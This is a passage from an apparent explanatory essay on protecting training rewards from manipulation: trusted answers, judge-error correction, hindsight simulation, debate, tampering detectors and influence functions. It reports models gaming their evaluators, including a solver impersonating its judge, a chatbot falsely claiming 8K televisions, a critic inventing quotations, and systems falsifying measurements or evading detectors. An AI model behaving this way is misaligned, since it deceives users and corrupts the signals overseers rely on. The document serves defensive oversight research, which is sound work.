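The closest match to a trusted sensor is a task whose correct answer the developer already knows, because nothing the model writes can change that answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model solves problems with whole-number answers and is rewarded by an evaluator that answers questions such as "Is the answer correct?". When the evaluator was never given the correct answers, long training raised the reward while accuracy fell. Including the correct answer in 1 per cent of the evaluator's prompts prevented this collapse.

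It is surprising that known answers for 1 per cent of the prompts were enough, because a trick that fooled the evaluator on the other 99 per cent would still earn an average reward of 0.99, while an honest model that solved 70 per cent of the problems would earn about 0.70. The paper's explanation is that the known answers also anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness on the other prompts. That may be right, but it gives little reason to expect 1 per cent to be enough elsewhere.

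Trusted answers can also measure an evaluator's errors. For example, an AI judge might approve 80 per cent of 10,000 answers. If experts check a random 200 of them and approve 62 per cent, where the judge approved 77 per cent, the judge's approval rate on that sample was 15 points too high. The corrected estimate for the whole set is therefore 65 per cent. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies this correction to rankings. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, and having the judge score more answers only makes it more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) treats the task as a classical measurement-error problem, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's failure rate from a similar mixture of a few expert labels and many labels from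 an AI judge. All three methods estimate how good a model is overall but don't correct the reward for any single answer.

The correction also goes out of date when training changes the answers. The method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the judge's error rates on good and bad answers, and assumes that these rates depend only on whether the answer is good. Suppose the judge approves 95 per cent of good answers, 20 per cent of short bad ones and 60 per cent of long bad ones. If the experts' sample contains equal numbers of short and long bad answers, the estimated approval rate for bad answers is 40 per cent. After training, every answer is long and half are good. The judge approves 77.5 per cent of them, and the correction gives (0.775 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or about 68 per cent good answers instead of 50. The paper suggests estimating the error rates separately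 for short and long answers, which would give exactly 50 per cent here, but a developer has to know to separate the answers by length.

Experts who label the current model's answers after each round of training may never see a rare trick. If it appears in one answer in 1,000, a random sample of 500 answers has a 61 per cent chance of missing it, and further training may still make it more common. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) tested this on writing clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task. Labelling samples from the model itself left the reward hacking in place, but labelling samples from an "envelope", a different distribution that reaches the rare outputs, reduced it. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) instead uses a small number of trusted rewards to set the weights for combining several imperfect models.

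A developer can test human evaluators by planting errors and counting how many they notice, much as a controller adds a secret signal to its commands and checks that the sensor readings respond. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44 per cent of the errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. If one assessment in 20 were wrong, fewer than one objection in five would be justified. The experts revised 21 per cent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, and 17 per cent where it was right. Such a test measures only how often evaluators miss the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

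### Outcomes instead of first impressions

A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation is rating what they expect from the purchase, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model simulates what the customer does and what happens next, and the evaluator sees this outcome before giving feedback.

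In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers on three products, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. Liang and colleagues scored each outcome by what they call *true utility*, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys a product without the feature they need. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 scores 0.8.

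A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. When Llama-2-7B was trained with PPO on immediate ratings, its satisfaction rating rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. When it was trained on ratings given after the simulated outcomes, the rating was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned, for instance, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

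They then tested chatbots based on Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who learned after their decision whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots, although one served customers much worse. This is good evidence for the mechanism because real people took part and the outcomes were facts about the products. However, the task was simple and the participants did not spend their own money.

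Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees only the first N steps of what follows, the resulting error shrinks exponentially as N grows. If each step's benefit lies between 0 and 1 and counts γ times as much as the step before, the error in comparing two options is at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, the total benefit over the whole future is at most 10, and the error is at most 3.1 with ten steps of hindsight and 0.05 with 50.

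The model that simulates the outcome may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate model does less harm than a misled customer, because the developer can keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The chatbot then can't raise its score by making the simulator optimistic. Decoupled approval relies on a similar separation between the agent's action and the error in its feedback. As a test, Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model as the simulator. It predicted outcomes less accurately, but true utility was still 0.12.

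The chatbot does influence what the customer chooses, though. If the simulator overestimated how long one brand's televisions last, training would push the chatbot towards recommending that brand, even if the chatbot never said anything false. The simulator in these experiments only had to judge whether a product met a stated requirement. Predicting the results of medical advice or a business plan is far harder, and Liang and colleagues concede that long, many-stage situations will need more adaptive simulation.

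The MONA experiments also suggest a problem with judging by outcomes. When approval depended on an action's consequences, the unwanted behaviour came back because the model could arrange the rewarded result itself. Hindsight helps when the model can misdescribe an outcome but can't fake it. It doesn't help when the model changes what the person wants. For example, Bob, the converted conspiracy theorist, would give an even better rating in hindsight.

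### Critics and debate

An evaluator who can't find a flaw in an answer may still be able to check one that somebody else points out. Developers can therefore have a second AI criticise the answer, or have two AIs debate it in front of a judge.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When several people's votes were combined, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one of the statements and answered questions. In an earlier experiment on claims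 about COVID-19, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while a single adviser did not help.

Rhetoric also sways judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, fill them with jargon, hide logical fallacies in them or anchor the reader on an early claim. Among 369 participants, these changes shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so average rhetoric probably has less effect. However, training a debater would also select for speeches that sway the judge. The researchers rewrote only one side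 at a time, and if both sides learned the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel.

The more important test is whether debate holds up during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed model as judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. In the ordinary version, without debate, the judge read only the solution. The solver learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90 per cent of cases less than a third of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

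In the debate version, the same model also played a critic arguing that the solution was wrong. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The judge's verdicts then stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 with rewards based on the correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but it matters more that accuracy stayed near the peak, because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

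This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's responses. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained this way will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. A limit of up to 150 words restrained the critic, but it also leaves little room to explain a subtle error.

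### When a critic adds independent evidence

A critic is useful only if it notices errors that the judge misses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three pairs, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself.

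In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge and made the judge less careful. One judge checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. They suggest measuring the judge's performance with and without a critic before relying on debate, which seems easy and sensible. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first critique, although Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round helped a weakened judge during training.

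The critic's errors also have to differ from those of the model it criticises. In Carro and colleagues' and Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the same model played both roles. Their opposing goals gave the critic a reason to look for flaws, but a critic can't report a flaw that the model can't recognise. Errors overlap less between raters of different kinds. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to identify synthetic images in legal evidence. Errors had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.84 between two AI models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between a person and a model. By the formula for the effective number of judges, four models with a correlation of 0.75 are equivalent to 1.23 independent judges, while one model and one person with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 1.54. The formula doesn't account for each rater's accuracy, so a careless person would add less.

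Carro and colleagues found the same benefit from variety among AI judges who discussed a debate before deciding. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 16.5 per cent of the time and wrong answers 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed models, minority judges gave up correct answers 11.1 per cent of the time and wrong answers 27.8 per cent of the time.

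Even good assistance takes attention, because someone has to sort the correct points from the false ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals and found that AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the best human reviewer. However, 92.3 per cent of the human's points were correct, and the AI reviewers' rates were 6 to 10 percentage points lower. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that it is not easy to give people useful help when they can see the output of an AI system known to be usually, but not always, right.

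### Looking for signs of tampering

A developer may have several measurements of a result and suspect that the system has falsified all of them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets to test whether a model's internal knowledge could expose this. In the simplest, a short program puts a diamond into a vault, a "robber" and a "protector" run code that may change its contents, and three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. In one case, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector's code has fixed the shine and the description at the right values, so all three measurements are positive.

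The detector can learn from a trusted set of simple programs where tampering never happens and a larger set where it sometimes does, with no labels showing which programs involve tampering. One method first trains a model to predict the measurements, then searches its internal representation for features that distinguish programs whose measurements disagree from trusted programs whose measurements agree. The idea is that a failed attempt at tampering leaves some measurements positive and others negative, and a successful attempt may produce a similar internal representation.

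On the diamond dataset, four methods beat simple baselines. On stories about an AI that deceives its auditors, the method based on disagreement did best but was far from perfect. On the most realistic dataset, where the detector had to recognise wrong code that passed its tests, no method came close to a model trained on the true labels. That dataset contained no strong traces of failed tampering. The method therefore shares a weakness with the residual: if a system always falsifies its measurements consistently, the detector has nothing to learn from.

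Newer training experiments suggest a simpler warning sign. In Kenton and colleagues' ordinary version, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as the solver learned to exploit the judge. A developer can see this change without knowing any correct answers. But with the weakened judge, evaluations became shorter in every version, including the one that worked best, so shorter evaluations don't necessarily mean that the solver is exploiting the judge.

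A detector is also easy to spoil by training against it, as the REALab agents that learned to evade one showed.

### Tracing bad labels

Some bad labels are already in the training data. An *influence function* estimates how much each label helped or harmed the reward model, judged by a small set of trusted comparisons. Suppose three thermometers read 20, 20 and 26, and the estimate is their average, 22. A trusted thermometer reads 20, so the squared error is 4. Giving the third reading slightly more weight would raise the error, and giving either of the others more weight would lower it. The exact rates are +16 for the third reading and −8 for each of the others. In general, the score of a label is

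−gᵥᵀ H⁻¹ g,

where g is the gradient of the label's own loss with respect to the reward model's parameters, gᵥ is the gradient of the loss on the trusted comparisons, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A large positive score marks a harmful label.

Computing H⁻¹ exactly is infeasible for a reward model with millions of adjustable parameters. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used an approximation and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They flipped some labels in a public dataset to favour longer answers and others to favour flattering ones. Their method ranked a flipped label above an unflipped one 80 per cent of the time for length and 71 per cent for flattery, compared with about 60 per cent for the other scoring methods.

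When the method was then applied to the original labels, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. Of the other 53, 38 were correct and 15 were ties, so a developer should have people review the flagged labels before deleting any.

As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to be chosen to expose the bias. To find a preference for length, Min and colleagues used comparisons in which the better answer was short. When they took trusted comparisons from a different dataset, the figure of 80 per cent fell to 62. The trusted data also has to be accurate. If the trusted thermometer had read 26, the method would have flagged both correct readings. And if an answer misled the experts as well as the ordinary evaluators, the experts' comparisons would confirm the bad labels.

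### Learning despite bad labels

A developer can also leave the bad labels in place and choose a learning method that tolerates a certain fraction of them. Suppose many people compare the same two answers, and an attacker replaces at most a fraction ε of the votes. If honest people choose the better answer with probability p, it still receives at least (1 − ε)p of the votes. It keeps its majority if p is greater than 1/(2(1 − ε)). Under the usual formula for evaluators' choices, this means that the gap between the two scores must be larger than

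ln(1/(1 − 2ε)).

If 10 per cent of the votes are corrupted, the order is safe for gaps above 0.22. If 30 per cent are corrupted, it is safe for gaps above 0.92, and if half are, no gap is large enough. Guarantees for learning from corrupted data generally work similarly, keeping the harm below a limit that grows with the corrupted fraction, ε.

These guarantees, like the one for corruption-tolerant Q-learning, assume that corruption affects only a limited share of the data. That may hold when the source is an outside attacker or a few careless workers, but not when an answer misleads nearly everyone who reads it.

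### Whether training could reach these sources too

A source of evidence stays useful only while the system in training can't influence it, and none of these is completely out of reach.

| Source of evidence | How training could reach it | What limits this |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with known answers | The model recognises them and behaves well only there | Making them look like ordinary tasks |
| Simulated outcomes | The model steers people towards choices the simulator overrates | The simulator never sees the conversation |
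| A critic or opponent | The critic learns to exploit the judge | Opposing rewards, limits on length |
| A tampering detector | The model finds forms of tampering that the detector misses | Keeping the detector out of the reward |
| Influence scores | The model's answers mislead the experts too | Trusted comparisons written without the model |
| Corruption-tolerant learning | One persuasive answer misleads more than the tolerated fraction | Nothing in the method itself |

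The methods in the first and fifth rows seem the best protected, because people can write a correct answer or a trusted comparison before the model has written anything. They also cover the narrowest range of tasks, since the people writing the answers or comparisons must already know what a good answer looks like.

A developer can reduce the pressure on a source of evidence by using the source only to check the finished model, never to reward it. Some pressure remains if the developer keeps retraining until a version passes. Suppose a check wrongly passes 10 per cent of bad models. A developer who tests up to ten bad models in turn will accept one 65 per cent of the time, even though none of them was trained against the check.
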